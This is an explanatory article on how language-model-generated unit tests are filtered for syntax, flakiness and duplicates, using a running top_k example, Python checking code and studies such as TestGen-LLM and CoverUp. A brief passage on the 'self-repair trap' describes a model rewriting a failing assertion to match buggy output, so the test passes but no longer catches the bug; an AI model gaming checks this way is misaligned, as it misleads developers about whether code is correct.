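# Unit tests written by language models: filtering for syntax, flakiness and duplicates, and the errors that remain

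## What a unit test is, and five ways a generated one can go wrong

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program, called the code under test, and checks the result. The code under test is usually a single function, method or class. Programmers keep unit tests beside the program and run them after each change, so that they notice mistakes early and can find the cause more easily. Writing good unit tests is slow, and can take more than 15% of development time according to surveys cited in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications.

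Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can easily write thousands of unit tests. Many of these tests are no good, so people who generate them in bulk use filters, which are automatic checks that discard some of the tests. Knowing what a test consists of helps explain what a filter can catch.

### The parts of a test

In Python a unit test can be a single line:

```python
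assert is_leap_year(1900) == False
```

The expression `is_leap_year(1900)` is an invocation, a call to a function with particular arguments. Python makes the call, compares the result with `False`, and raises an error if they differ. The test fails if there is an error and passes otherwise. Longer tests first set up objects, files or database records. A test suite is a set of tests that people use together.

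The comparison with `False` is the oracle, the general name for whatever decides whether an observed result is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the leap-year function to show why the oracle is the hard part. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Anyone can run the function on 1900, but to tell whether the result is right, the tester has to know independently that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, nobody has a list of right answers.

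This difficulty is the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. It treats an oracle as a function D that takes a record, a, of what a tester did to the program and how the program responded, and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if it is not. D may have no answer for some records. The survey compares D with an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which is always right. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything D accepts is acceptable. D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that D accepts everything acceptable. In general no practical oracle is both sound and complete, and unsoundness and incompleteness appear below as two different faults in tests.

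A test's right answers can come from the specification, the statement of what the function should do. It can be a formula in logic, but for small functions it is more often a docstring, the sentence or two that a programmer puts at the top of the function. Mughal and Bilal count any explicit description of intended behaviour as a specification if a person can inspect it. An instruction such as "write assertions for this method" does not qualify, since it contains nothing about what the method is for.

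Another source of expected answers is a reference implementation, a version of the function that people trust to be correct. Running it once on any input gives an expected answer, which is only as trustworthy as the implementation.

### A running example

The function `top_k` takes a list of words and a number k. Its specification requires it to return the k most frequent words, most frequent first, with ties in alphabetical order. Here are a correct version, which can serve as the reference implementation, and a buggy one.

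```python
from collections import Counter

# correct version
def top_k(words, k):
    return sorted(set(words), key=lambda w: (-words.count(w), w))[:k]

# buggy version
def top_k(words, k):
    return [w for w, _ in Counter(words).most_common(k)]
```

The correct version removes repeats with `set`, then sorts the remaining words by the negative of their counts, which puts frequent words first, and breaks ties alphabetically. The slice `[:k]` keeps the first k words. The buggy version counts the words with `Counter`, a class in Python's standard library, and takes the k most common.

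Given the list `["pear", "fig", "pear", "fig", "kiwi"]` and k = 2, the correct version returns `["fig", "pear"]`, since both words occur twice and "fig" comes before "pear" alphabetically. The buggy version returns `["pear", "fig"]`. With k = 1, the two versions return different words.

The buggy version always breaks ties by first appearance, so rerunning it won't reveal the mistake. Python's documentation used to describe the order of equal counts in `most_common` as arbitrary, but Hettinger (2019), in *bpo-36057 Update docs and tests for ordering in collections.Counter*, changed the text to say that elements with equal counts come in the order in which they first appear.

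The specification leaves some cases open, such as when k is larger than the number of distinct words. The correct version then returns all the distinct words, but a version that raised an error would also meet the specification.

### Regression testing and conformance testing

People use tests for two purposes, and the purpose determines where the expected answer should come from. Regression testing checks whether the code still behaves as it did before a change. Conformance testing checks whether the code meets its specification. *Overview of Conformance Testing* (1999), from the US standards agency NIST, states that conformance testing is impossible without specified requirements.

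Suppose a project contains the buggy `top_k`. A regression tool runs it on the fruit list, gets `["pear", "fig"]`, and records that as the expected answer. The resulting test passes now but will fail when somebody fixes the tie-breaking. A conformance tester writes a test with the same call but works out the expected answer, `["fig", "pear"]`, from the specification. That test fails immediately, which reveals the bug.

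The recorded kind is easy to produce by machine, because the expected values come from running the code under test. *Pynguin* (Lukasczyk and Fraser, 2022) describes a Python tool that runs each generated test on the original code and on deliberately altered copies. Where the returned values differ, the tool writes assertions that expect the original's value. In one example, the code under test is a function that classifies triangles by their sides. One of the generated tests passes in sides of 4271, 4271 and −3706 and expects "Isosceles triangle", because the function returned that, even though no triangle has a side of negative length. The test is usable as a regression test, but it is no evidence that the function handles triangles properly.

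A test that must pass on the current version of the code cannot catch a bug that is already in it. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025), which grew out of test generation at Meta, calls this limitation the Regression Only Trap. It defines a hardening test for a version R as one that passes on R and rightly fails on at least one possible next version. A test can meet this definition even if it is wrong to pass on R. In the paper's example, a new product in a database should start with an empty list of supplier locations, and a test checks `not locs`. Python treats both an empty list and `None` as false, so the test passes even if the code already has a bug that sets the field to `None`. A strong hardening test must also be right to pass on R, which here means checking that the value is a list of length zero. Software cannot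 in general establish whether a pass is right, so at Meta an engineer reviews each proposed test before it is added.

Much of the research on language models has the same limitation or a similar one. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve a language model, and in just over half of them the oracle uses no specification. Such methods can be used on undocumented code, but a test's result may not match whether the code is correct. The faults below therefore have to be judged against the specification, not against what the current code does.

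### Five faults

A generated test may not run, which is at least easy to notice. The text may break off in the middle, call a function that does not exist, or pass the wrong number of arguments. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four recent models write tests for 895 complex Java functions under four styles of prompt. Of the 14,320 tests, 19.7% failed to run successfully, for reasons ranging from compilation errors to exceptions at run time. An earlier study of Python tests, *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025), found indentation errors in the output of only one of its three models, Amazon Q Developer, which had left many tests unfinished.

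A flaky test both passes and fails on unchanged code under the same conditions. For example, a test that picks a year at random and expects `is_leap_year` to return `False` passes about three times in four. A single run can't show that the test is flaky, and when it fails, a developer may waste time looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Random numbers, the clock, the network and the timing of parallel threads can all make a test flaky. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026), which covers tests for database systems, found that flaky tests were often more prevalent among generated tests than among the projects' existing tests.

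Duplicate tests are less of a problem. Two copies of a test pass and fail together, so the second adds running time without changing any verdict. Duplicates also make the number of tests misleading, since a suite of fifty may check no more than five would. Tests can be duplicates without matching character for character, and it is hard to decide how different two tests must be for both to be worth keeping.

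A weak test is one that few or no faulty implementations fail. Harman and colleagues give the extreme example of `Assert(True)`, which builds on any version of any program and can never fail. Real weak tests are harder to spot, and the weakness can be in the oracle or the input. A test that calls `is_leap_year(1900)` and checks only that the call does not crash has a weak oracle, which accepts wrong answers as well as right ones. Barr and colleagues call such an oracle unsound. The test `is_leap_year(2024) == True` has a correct oracle but a weak input. A function that omits the century rule also passes it, and only an input like 1900 would expose the error.

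Something similar can happen with `top_k`. The Python documentation illustrates `most_common` with the letters of "abracadabra", in which "a" occurs five times and "b" and "r" twice each. The example includes a tie, but "b" precedes "r" both in the word and in the alphabet, so both versions of `top_k` return a, b, r, and a test built on this example would not detect the bug.

Some weakness is unavoidable, because a suite can only sample what a program does. In an example from NIST's overview, a page with thirteen fields and three possible inputs for each has 1,594,323 combinations. But language models also sample unevenly. When a function took Boolean arguments, the tests that Shi and colleagues collected covered the relevant values more than 93% of the time on average. They covered null arguments in 34.8% of the cases where these applied, empty ones in 38.8% and negative numbers in 23.8%.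 Tests written by people also lean towards ordinary inputs, so the models may well have learned this from their training data.

Last, a test can be wrong, meaning that it fails some implementation that meets the specification. The plainest case is a test that contradicts the specification, as `is_leap_year(1900) == True` contradicts the leap-year rule. A test is also wrong if it requires behaviour that the specification leaves open, in which case it is called over-specified. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that must return its input in sorted order, and a test that expects one particular order among items with equal sort keys. If the requirement does not fix that order, the test rejects legitimate code. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the oracle of such a test is incomplete.

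Wrong tests are common enough to matter. In the Python study, the tests from all three models contained assertion errors, among 151 errors of all kinds. Shi and colleagues attribute 15.6% of test failures to incorrect assertions. They note that such tests can still add to coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that a suite executes, because the code runs before the assertion fails.

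Both studies could attribute failures to the tests because they assumed the code was correct. The Python study, for instance, ran its tests on solutions from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. In everyday use, nobody knows yet whether the code is correct, so a failed assertion can mean that either the code or the test is wrong, and the failure looks the same in both cases. A filter that discards every failing test therefore discards tests that have found a bug along with the wrong ones.

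### Ten candidate tests

The following tests are invented, but they resemble what a model might return given the specification of `top_k` and its signature (the function's name, parameters and any declared types).

```
 (1)  assert top_k(["a","b","a"], 1) == ["a"]
 (2)  assert top_k( ['a', 'b', 'a'], 1 )==['a']
 (3)  assert top_k(["a","b"], 2) ==
 (4)  assert top_words(["a"], 1) == ["a"]
 (5)  assert top_k(["a","b","a"]) == ["a"]
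 (6)  assert list(set(top_k(["b","a"], 2))) == ["a","b"]
 (7)  assert isinstance(top_k(["a"], 1), list)
 (8)  assert top_k(["b","a"], 1) == ["b"]
 (9)  assert top_k(["b","a"], 1) == ["a"]
(10)  assert top_k(["a"], -1) == []
```

Test 3 is printed in full and ends at the equals signs. In test 7, `isinstance` checks that the returned value is a list. Some of the ten tests pass on both versions of `top_k`, some on only one, and some on neither.

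### Test generation before language models

Tools that write tests are older than language models. *Feedback-directed random test generation* (Pacheco, Lahiri and colleagues, 2007) introduced the method behind Randoop, a Java tool that strings together random method calls, runs each sequence as soon as it is built, and discards the redundant and illegal ones. EvoSuite, also for Java, and Pynguin instead search for tests that raise coverage, then add assertions that record what the code currently does. Chu and colleagues point out that a coverage target does not encode what the program is for, and that such a search may need many trials to find an ordinary input such as a valid IP address.

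## How models are asked for tests, and how a filter pipeline is put together

A language model can write tests from a prompt alone, whereas search-based tools need a measurable target such as coverage. Prompting an existing model is the usual method and plays a part in 92% of the publications that Chu and colleagues reviewed. The person who writes the prompt decides what information the model gets about the function and how much of each test it has to write, and both decisions affect which faults appear in the results.

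### What goes into the prompt

The shortest useful prompt contains only the signature and the docstring. Takerngsaksiri, Charakorn and colleagues (2024), in *PyTester*, use such prompts to support test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. Adapted to `top_k`, their prompt looks like this:

```python
def top_k(words, k):
    """Return the k most frequent words, most frequent first,
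    with ties in alphabetical order."""
    pass

# check the correctness of the 'top_k' function
assert
```

The model continues the text after `assert`. The prompt contains no code, so the model can't copy a bug from it, but it has to work out every expected answer itself. In one example from the study, GPT-3.5 wrote tests for a function that flips the signs of K numbers in a list to make their sum as large as possible. For the list −2, 9, −8, 8, 7 and three flips, the expected value in the model's test is 32. The right answer is 30, since the first two flips make every number positive and the third has to turn the 2 negative again.

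Most tools include the code in the prompt. A test for a real project has to import the right modules and build objects with the right arguments, and a docstring rarely explains how. Chu and colleagues cite two evaluations in which the most common compilation error was unresolved symbols, names the compiler cannot find. Including more code can also lower the share of tests that compile. In a benchmark they describe, 29.9% of the tests from the model CodeLlama compiled when the prompt held a simplified version of the surrounding class, and 23.1% when it held the whole class.

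If the prompt includes the code, the model can copy bugs from it into the tests. A model that reads the buggy `top_k` may trace the call `top_k(["b","a"], 1)`, conclude that it returns `["b"]`, and write test 8 from the list of candidates. The test contradicts the specification but passes on the buggy code. Leaving the code out of the prompt may not prevent this. Liang and colleagues point out that if a model writes a docstring from buggy code, and a second model writes tests from that docstring alone, the tests still depend on the buggy code.

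Existing tests can go into the prompt as examples of how the project sets up objects and names tests. *Automated Test Suite Enhancement Using Large Language Models with Few-shot Prompting* (Chudic and Çalıklı, 2026) compared examples written by people with examples from Pynguin and from a language model. The human-written ones led to the most correct new tests and the highest coverage. It also helped to pick examples whose problem description and code both resembled those of the function being tested.

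An issue report, such as "`top_k(['pear', 'fig'], 1)` returns pear, should be fig", describes what went wrong and often what should have happened. LIBRO, one of the systems in Liang and colleagues' survey, uses a language model to generate tests from such reports. A good test of this kind fails on the buggy version and passes on the repaired one, which is easy to check once a repair exists. The method reproduces bugs that somebody has already noticed, so other methods are still needed to look for new ones.

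### What the model has to write

Models are better at choosing a test's input than at working out the expected output. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) reports that models prompted for a test that would break a faulty program often found an input that triggered the error but gave the wrong expected output. Tests sampled without that instruction more often had the right expected output, but their inputs were often too simple to trigger the error.

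This is a reason to ask the model only for inputs and get the expected outputs elsewhere. For `top_k`, the model would return `(["b","a"], 1)` and the reference implementation would supply `["a"]`. When there is no reference implementation, a Python interpreter can help calculate the expected outputs. TestChain, a system that Chu and colleagues describe, does this in a separate step after designing the inputs.

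A model can also write a program that generates inputs. For `top_k` it might be this:

```python
import random

def random_case():
    n = random.randint(0, 8)
    words = [random.choice("abc") for _ in range(n)]
    return words, random.randint(1, 4)
```

Because there are only three possible words, ties are frequent, and about one call in five gives different results on the two versions of `top_k`. One request to the model is therefore enough to get any number of inputs. But the generator doesn't supply the right answers, and it will also produce cases the specification doesn't cover, such as a k larger than the number of distinct words. Taking the expected answers for those cases from the reference implementation leads to over-specified tests.

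### Sampling and feedback

One way to get good tests from an unreliable model is to prompt it many times and keep the tests that pass the filters. The temperature setting controls how random the model's output is. At zero, the same prompt nearly always produces the same answer, while higher settings produce more variety but also more mistakes. The attempts are independent, so the requests can run in parallel and go to several models at once.

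The alternative is a feedback loop, in which a tool runs each test and reports any problems to the model. CoverUp, a Python tool (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2024), first measures which lines and branches the existing tests miss. For each function or class with gaps, it sends the model the code with the missed lines marked and requests tests that execute them. If the new tests pass and raise coverage, CoverUp keeps them. Otherwise it sends back the error message or a list of the lines still missed and requests a corrected version, at most twice. The model can also request the definition of any name in the code.

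Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger tried CoverUp on 425 Python modules with the model GPT-4o at temperature zero. Of the successful tests, 60.3% needed only the initial prompt, 27.2% needed one correction and 12.4% needed two. The resulting suites covered 60% of lines and branches, against 34% for a stripped-down version that only requested tests. They also removed parts of CoverUp one at a time. Without the error messages, coverage fell by 16 percentage points, and without the additional context by 7. Removing the coverage information lowered coverage by only 1.5 points, but the model then wrote 11,222 test functions instead of 7,366. The full version cost $399 in model fees and the stripped-down one $75.

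Repair works well for tests that don't build. In *Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests* (2026), a study of firmware, a loop of up to ten rounds produced tests that compiled and linked for 73 of 76 functions. Repairing a failed assertion, however, can hide a bug. If the project contains the buggy `top_k` and the model writes test 9, which correctly expects `["a"]`, the test fails, and the error message from pytest, a common Python test runner, shows that the function returned `["b"]`. The easiest correction is to change the expected answer to `["b"]`, which turns test 9 into test 8. This is a valid repair for CoverUp, which produces regression tests and assumes that the code is correct, but in conformance testing it destroys a test that had found a bug. Liang and colleagues cite research on this "self-repair trap", in which repeated repair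 can favour assertions that are easier to pass.

### TestGen-LLM, Meta's pipeline

Meta's TestGen-LLM discards bad tests instead of repairing them. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes how it adds tests to engineers' existing test classes in Kotlin, a language for Android apps. It uses two of Meta's internal models and four prompts. The last two columns below show how many successful tests each prompt found that the other three did not.

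| Prompt | What it contains | What it requests | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `extend_test` | test class only | tests for extra corner cases | 1 | 2 |
| `extend_coverage` | test class and code | tests that raise coverage | 2 | 5 |
| `corner_cases` | test class and code | tests for corner cases that the original missed | 1 | 1 |
| `statement_to_complete` | test class and code | nothing directly: the text introduces an extended test class and stops, and the model continues it | 0 | 2 |

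The numbers are too small to rank the prompts with confidence. Still, `extend_test` produced tests that no other prompt did, even though the model could not see the code. This supports using a mix of prompts, which is easy here because every candidate goes through the same filters.

The filters run in a fixed order. The tool first builds each test and discards any that do not build. It runs the rest once and discards those that fail, since it cannot distinguish a wrong assertion from a real bug. It then repeats the run and keeps only tests that pass five times out of five. Finally, it measures line coverage and discards any test that covers no lines the existing tests miss. A later version also removes duplicates of earlier tests.

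Suppose `top_k` has no tests yet, the project contains the correct version, and the ten candidates go through these filters in order. The first step removes test 3, which does not parse. Tests 4 and 5 use a wrong function name and too few arguments. Kotlin's compiler would reject such tests, but in Python the errors appear only when the tests run, so the second step removes both, along with test 8. Test 6 depends on the order in which Python happens to store a set, and five runs will probably catch it. That leaves tests 1, 2, 7, 9 and 10. The body of `top_k` is a single line, so test 1 already covers all of it, and the coverage filter removes the other four. Test 1 also passes on the buggy version. If the project had contained the buggy version instead, test 1 would still have been the only one left, but the second step would have removed test 9 and the last step test 8.

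The coverage filter also removed many tests at Meta, where most classes are longer than one line. Alshahwan and colleagues ran the tool on 86 Kotlin components from Instagram, each with an existing test class. For 75% of the test classes, it produced at least one new test that built. For 57%, it produced one that also passed reliably, and for 25%, one that added coverage as well. These are shares of classes, according to the body of the paper, although its abstract gives them as shares of test cases and Chudic and Çalıklı repeat the 25% that way. The success rate per attempt was much lower. When Meta deployed the tool in late 2023, 831 of 23,535 attempts for Instagram (about 4%) and 490 of 8,996 for Facebook (about 5%) passed all the filters.

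Meta applied the tool to 1,979 test classes, making about 16 attempts per class, and improved 196 of them, or 10%. If each attempt had had an independent 4% chance of success, about half the classes would have gained a test. Some classes probably had little left to cover. The attempts were also far from independent, because Meta had set the default temperature to zero and both models often returned almost identical tests for the same prompt. In experiments before deployment, temperature zero had done best, but only by a small margin over 0.2 and 0.5.

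Over the three deployments at Meta, the tool proposed 339 changes, each with a single test that had passed the filters. Engineers accepted 196 and rejected or abandoned 69, 61 got no review, and the team withdrew 13. Engineers accepted 74% of the changes that received a verdict and 58% of all changes. Alshahwan and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 73%, which seems to leave out the changes that nobody judged. Reasons for rejection included testing a trivial method and having no assertion, a fault that can get past every filter.

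The reviewers liked that the new tests followed the style of the test class they extended, including its naming and custom assertions. The same tendency can also lead a model to copy outdated habits that are still common in the code it learned from. Most of the accepted tests added little coverage. In the first deployment, one test accounted for 1,326 of the 1,460 lines that the tool's 17 tests covered, and six of the 17 covered only one new line each.

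### What newer models produce before filtering

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, ran CoverUp and three other tools with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 on six complete Java projects. They compared the tools with a plain method that sends the model a class, asks for tests with 100% coverage, and allows up to five rounds of repair. With GPT-4o-mini, the plain method covered 50% of lines, the best of the four tools covered 42%, and CoverUp covered 39%.

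Feedback may still be useful, since the plain method has its own repair loop. The result fits Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger's finding that error messages accounted for most of CoverUp's effectiveness. The replication also ran CoverUp's method on Java, whereas the original tool is for Python.

Even with the best-performing approach, many tests failed to compile or pass. When each prompt covered a single method, 82% of the tests compiled and 59% passed, on average over the three models. When each prompt covered a whole class, 79% compiled and 56% passed. Some failures came from wrong expected answers and others from badly simulated dependencies, and the researchers found it hard to tell the two apart. In about 4% of the files, the model had added its own classes or interfaces. Some of these replaced parts of the project's code, so tests that ran against them did little to check the original.

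All three models were well behind the best available by 2026. Shi and colleagues collected tests from more recent models. The share of unusable test files was 13.4% for GPT-5.4, 15.3% for Gemini-3.6-flash, 17.5% for Gemma-4-31B and 65.3% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. These rates include placeholder files that one of the four prompting methods left behind when it produced no test. They count whole files, not single tests, so they are not directly comparable with Konstantinou and colleagues' figures. The functions were complex, but each came packaged to run on its own, which removes much of the work of setting up a test.

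The rates are worse inside full repositories. In *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark of test generation in five languages, 57.4% of the tests compiled on average over all models. Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.2 got many of the best scores, but getting the setup and expected answers right was still the main obstacle to a passing test. So a better model leaves less for the first filters to remove, but how much less depends heavily on the project.

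### Training a model on the filters

A filter can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things and adjusts towards whatever scores well. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues trained a small model, PyTester, with this reward:

R = R<sub>syntax</sub> + R<sub>exec</sub> + R<sub>cov</sub> − P<sub>syntax</sub> − P<sub>exec</sub> − P<sub>assert</sub>

A test receives R<sub>syntax</sub> if it parses and R<sub>exec</sub> if it runs and passes on a reference implementation. A passing test also receives R<sub>cov</sub>, which grows with the share of the reference's lines that the test executes. The three penalties apply to tests that do not parse, tests that crash, and tests that fail their assertion. On programming problems from the APPS benchmark, 99% of PyTester's tests parsed and 84% passed on the reference, better than GPT-3.5. The reference is needed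 only during training, and afterwards the model writes tests from the signature and docstring alone.

Like a coverage filter, the reward doesn't measure whether a test can detect bugs. Test 7 checks only that `top_k(["a"], 1)` returns a list, but it parses, passes and covers the whole function, so it would get the same reward as test 9, which detects the tie-breaking bug.

*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, a system that trains a test generator and a code-writing model against each other. The generator is rewarded for exposing faults in the other model's solutions. UTRL would give test 7 little credit, since nearly any attempt at `top_k` returns a list. But a wrong test can make correct solutions fail, so training also requires some evidence of what is right. According to Liang and colleagues, UTRL uses reference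 programs as well as sampled ones. The reward in *ATGen* (2025) explicitly covers both requirements, giving equal weight to a correct expected answer, breaking a buggy program, and the right format. Its training set has 16,822 pairs of a problem and a buggy program, and a trusted solution for each problem is used to check the expected answer.

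## Syntax and signature checks: does the test run and call the right function?

A program can find many broken tests without running anything, by comparing their text with the function's signature. A test of `top_k` has to meet four conditions, each stricter than the one before:

1. The text parses, which means that it is grammatical Python.
2. The test calls the target function by name.
3. The arguments in the call fit the function's parameters.
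4. The argument values are ones that the function is meant to accept.

For any function, a few lines of Python can check a test's syntax, the name of the function it calls and the arguments it passes. Checking the values is harder to automate because it requires knowing the specification.

### Parsing the output and checking the calls

A model's reply usually contains several tests, and Python's parser rejects a whole text if any part of it has a syntax error. If the program parsed the ten candidate tests together, the unfinished test 3 would make all ten fail. The program therefore has to split the reply into separate tests first. Here each test is a single line that begins with `assert`, so the program splits the reply at that word.

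```python
import ast, inspect, re

def split_tests(reply):
    return re.split(r"(?m)^(?=assert\b)", reply)

def check(test, name, signature):
    try:
        tree = ast.parse(test)
    except SyntaxError:
        return "does not parse"
    calls = [n for n in ast.walk(tree)
             if isinstance(n, ast.Call)
             and getattr(n.func, "id", None) == name]
    if not calls:
        return "no call to " + name
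    for call in calls:
        keywords = {k.arg: k.value for k in call.keywords}
        try:
            signature.bind(*call.args, **keywords)
        except TypeError:
            return "arguments do not fit"
    return "keep"
```

`ast.parse` turns source code into a syntax tree in which every call, name and comparison is a node. `ast.walk` visits every node, so the program also finds nested calls, such as the one in test 6, where `top_k` is inside `set` and `set` is inside `list`. `inspect.signature(top_k)` returns the function's signature. Without running `top_k`, the signature's `bind` method pairs arguments with parameters by the same rules as a real call and raises a `TypeError` if they don't fit. If nobody has written the function yet, a stub with an empty body can supply the signature.

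The program returns "does not parse" for test 3 and "no call to top_k" for test 4, which calls `top_words`. It returns "arguments do not fit" for test 5, because k is missing and has no default value. It keeps the other seven tests.

Running the tests would also have removed these three. Checking the text first makes the source of the fault clearer, since a `TypeError` at run time can come from a bad call in the test or a bug inside the function. This check also works before there is any code to test.

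If a reply includes an explanation after the last test, that text can be read as part of the test and cause a syntax error, so a practical version of the check strips it first. Replies can also stop at a length limit, which is one way that tests like number 3 arise. A cut in a slightly different place can leave a test that still parses. If the text had ended three characters earlier, test 3 would read `assert top_k(["a","b"], 2)`, which passes on both versions of `top_k` because Python treats any non-empty list as true. It is safer to drop the last test of any reply that reached the limit, even if the test parses.

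The syntax tree also makes it possible to keep a test input that a model has chosen and replace the model's answer. *testcase utils*, a script on Hugging Face, goes through a test file's assertions and separates each input from its expected output.

### CodeT's extraction rule

A looser rule is good enough for some purposes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, used generated tests to choose among a model's own solutions to a programming problem. Their system keeps a statement as a test if it starts with `assert`, contains the function's name and is syntactically correct. It draws 100 replies per problem, each at most 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), and keeps the first five valid tests from each, for up to 500 tests per problem.

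This rule removes tests 3 and 4 from the ten candidates but keeps test 5, because it doesn't check arguments. It would also keep `assert top_k`, which names the function without calling it. Python treats every function as true, so this statement passes for any `top_k`. Neither mistake does much harm in CodeT. Test 5 fails on every solution that requires k, and `assert top_k` passes on every solution, so they hardly affect how solutions rank against each other. But in a suite that developers keep, test 5 would always fail.

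On HumanEval problems, the rule kept an average of 391 tests per problem from code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, and 56 from CodeGen, an open model whose replies contained a lot of other text. All the models in the study are out of date, but the figures show how much the number of tests kept can vary between models with the same prompt and rule.

The number of valid tests a model produces is a poor guide to how many are correct. InCoder, another open model, produced 390 valid tests per problem, almost the same as code-davinci-002, but Chen and colleagues found that the OpenAI models' tests had the right expected answer much more often. Code-cushman-001 produced the most valid tests, 411 per problem, although it was weaker at programming than code-davinci-002.

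### Good tests that the checks drop

The program above suits one-line assertions. Tests in real projects are usually functions, and some good ones fail a check on syntax, name or arguments. Here are three examples for pytest.

```python
def test_missing_k():
    with pytest.raises(TypeError):
        top_k(["a"])

def expect(words, k, answer):
    assert top_k(words, k) == answer

def test_tie():
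    expect(["b", "a"], 1, ["a"])

@pytest.mark.parametrize("words, k, answer", [
    (["b", "a"], 1, ["a"]),
    (["a", "b", "a"], 1, ["a"]),
])
def test_table(words, k, answer):
    assert top_k(words, k) == answer
```

The test `test_missing_k` leaves out an argument on purpose and passes if Python raises an error. The program treats it the same as test 5 and drops it. Exempting calls inside `pytest.raises` from the check solves this. For `top_k` the loss would be small anyway, because the test checks a rule of Python, not code the programmer wrote.

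Losing `test_tie` is worse because it makes the same check as test 9 and would expose the tie-breaking bug. It calls `top_k` through the helper function `expect`, so the program finds no call to `top_k` if it searches only `test_tie`. The program could also search the helpers in the same file. Or it could run the test and record whether any line of `top_k` executes, which detects calls by any route but requires a version of the code that runs.

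A parametrised test such as `test_table` runs once for each row of its table. The whole function meets all the conditions, but a rule that extracts assertions, as CodeT's does, keeps only the last line. That line parses, contains the name `top_k` and has two arguments, but it fails when it runs because `words` has no value outside the test function. An extracted assertion that uses a fixture, a function that prepares objects for a test, fails for the same reason. Some programmers shorten the call to `top_k(*case)`, where the star spreads a row of the table over the parameters. The syntax tree then contains a single argument, so `bind` wrongly reports that `k` is missing.

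CodeT avoids most of these problems by ending its prompt with the word `assert`, which leads the model to write one-line tests. If the prompt allows whole test functions, the program should split the reply into those functions and keep the imports and helpers with them.

Strict rules do less harm when used to clean training data, because there are plenty of examples to spare. *Less Is More* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CleanTest, a tool for filtering two large collections of Java methods paired with tests, Methods2Test and Atlas. CleanTest parses each pair and removes those with syntax errors or empty methods. It then requires at least one call in the test to match the method's name, number of parameters and parameter types. A test that calls the method only through a helper fails this rule. The paper's example of an irrelevant test is paired with the method `getWeight` but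 calls `getMatchingWeight`. That method could well call `getWeight` itself, which would make the test relevant.

CleanTest flagged 43.52% of the tests in Methods2Test and 29.65% of those in Atlas as noise. Many of the flagged tests in Methods2Test weren't broken, because annotations, which are labels attached to a method and often only produce documentation, accounted for 41.64%. In Atlas, nearly all the noise was syntax errors. Zhang and colleagues trained four models on the original and the cleaned data, and the tests from the models trained on cleaned data detected 21% more bugs. The cleaning also included a third filter, which removes tests with low predicted coverage, so the 21% doesn't measure the effect of the syntax and signature checks alone.

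### What a compiler adds

The call `top_k("aba", 1)` passes a string instead of a list of words, but it meets the conditions on syntax, name and number of arguments. It also runs, because Python can count the letters in a string just as it counts the words in a list, and both versions return `["a"]`. In Java, Kotlin or C++, the signature would declare `words` as a list of strings, so the test would not compile. The compiler also checks every other name in the test file, including imports, constructors and helpers. Python programmers can get a similar check by declaring types and running a separate type checker.

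Because a compiler checks so much, it rejects many generated tests. Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in C++ in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*. They gave GPT-4o each existing test file and asked for an extended version with extra corner cases, much like one of the prompts in TestGen-LLM. They did not try to repair files that failed to compile. For MySQL, an open-source database, 173 of 260 extended files compiled (67%). For SAP HANA, a commercial database whose code is not public, 707 of 1,525 compiled (46%). A Mistral model did worse on both, with 57% for MySQL and 40% for SAP HANA.

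The gap probably arose because GPT-4o had never seen SAP HANA's code, which couldn't have been in its training data. The prompt contained only the test file, so the model had to guess the names and parameters of anything the file didn't already use. Berndt and colleagues favour this explanation. But the comparison covers only two projects, and SAP HANA's test code is highly customised, which may also have made it harder to extend.

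These rates are for whole files, and one bad test can stop a file from compiling. The SAP HANA files that did compile had gained about four tests each. If tests failed independently, a 46% rate for files would correspond to about 83% for single tests, close to the Java rates of 79% and 82% that Konstantinou and colleagues measured. Compiling each new test separately would keep the good tests in a file, but a large C++ project takes a long time to build.

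A high compile rate doesn't guarantee a high pass rate. Konstantinou and colleagues compared three models and found that GPT-4o-mini had the highest compile rate but the lowest pass rate when each prompt covered a whole class. Its compile rate was 89% and its pass rate was 51%, compared with 82% and 62% for DeepSeek V3.

### Argument values and input validators

Test 10 calls `top_k(["a"], -1)`. The call parses, uses the right function name and would compile, since −1 is an integer, but the specification doesn't cover negative numbers. Test 10 expects an empty list, and both versions of `top_k` happen to return one. With two words, as in `top_k(["a","b"], -1)`, the buggy version still returns an empty list, but the correct version returns `["a"]`, because the slice `[:-1]` removes the last item. Neither result is wrong under the specification. A version that raised an error for negative k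 would also meet the specification, but it would fail test 10.

One way to catch such tests is an input validator, a function that returns true if an input is one that the specification allows. For `top_k` it could look like this:

```python
def validate_input(words, k):
    return (isinstance(words, list)
            and all(isinstance(w, str) for w in words)
            and isinstance(k, int)
            and 0 <= k <= len(set(words)))
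```

The last line rules out negative k and k larger than the number of distinct words, the two cases that the specification leaves open. Of the seven tests left, the validator removes only test 10.

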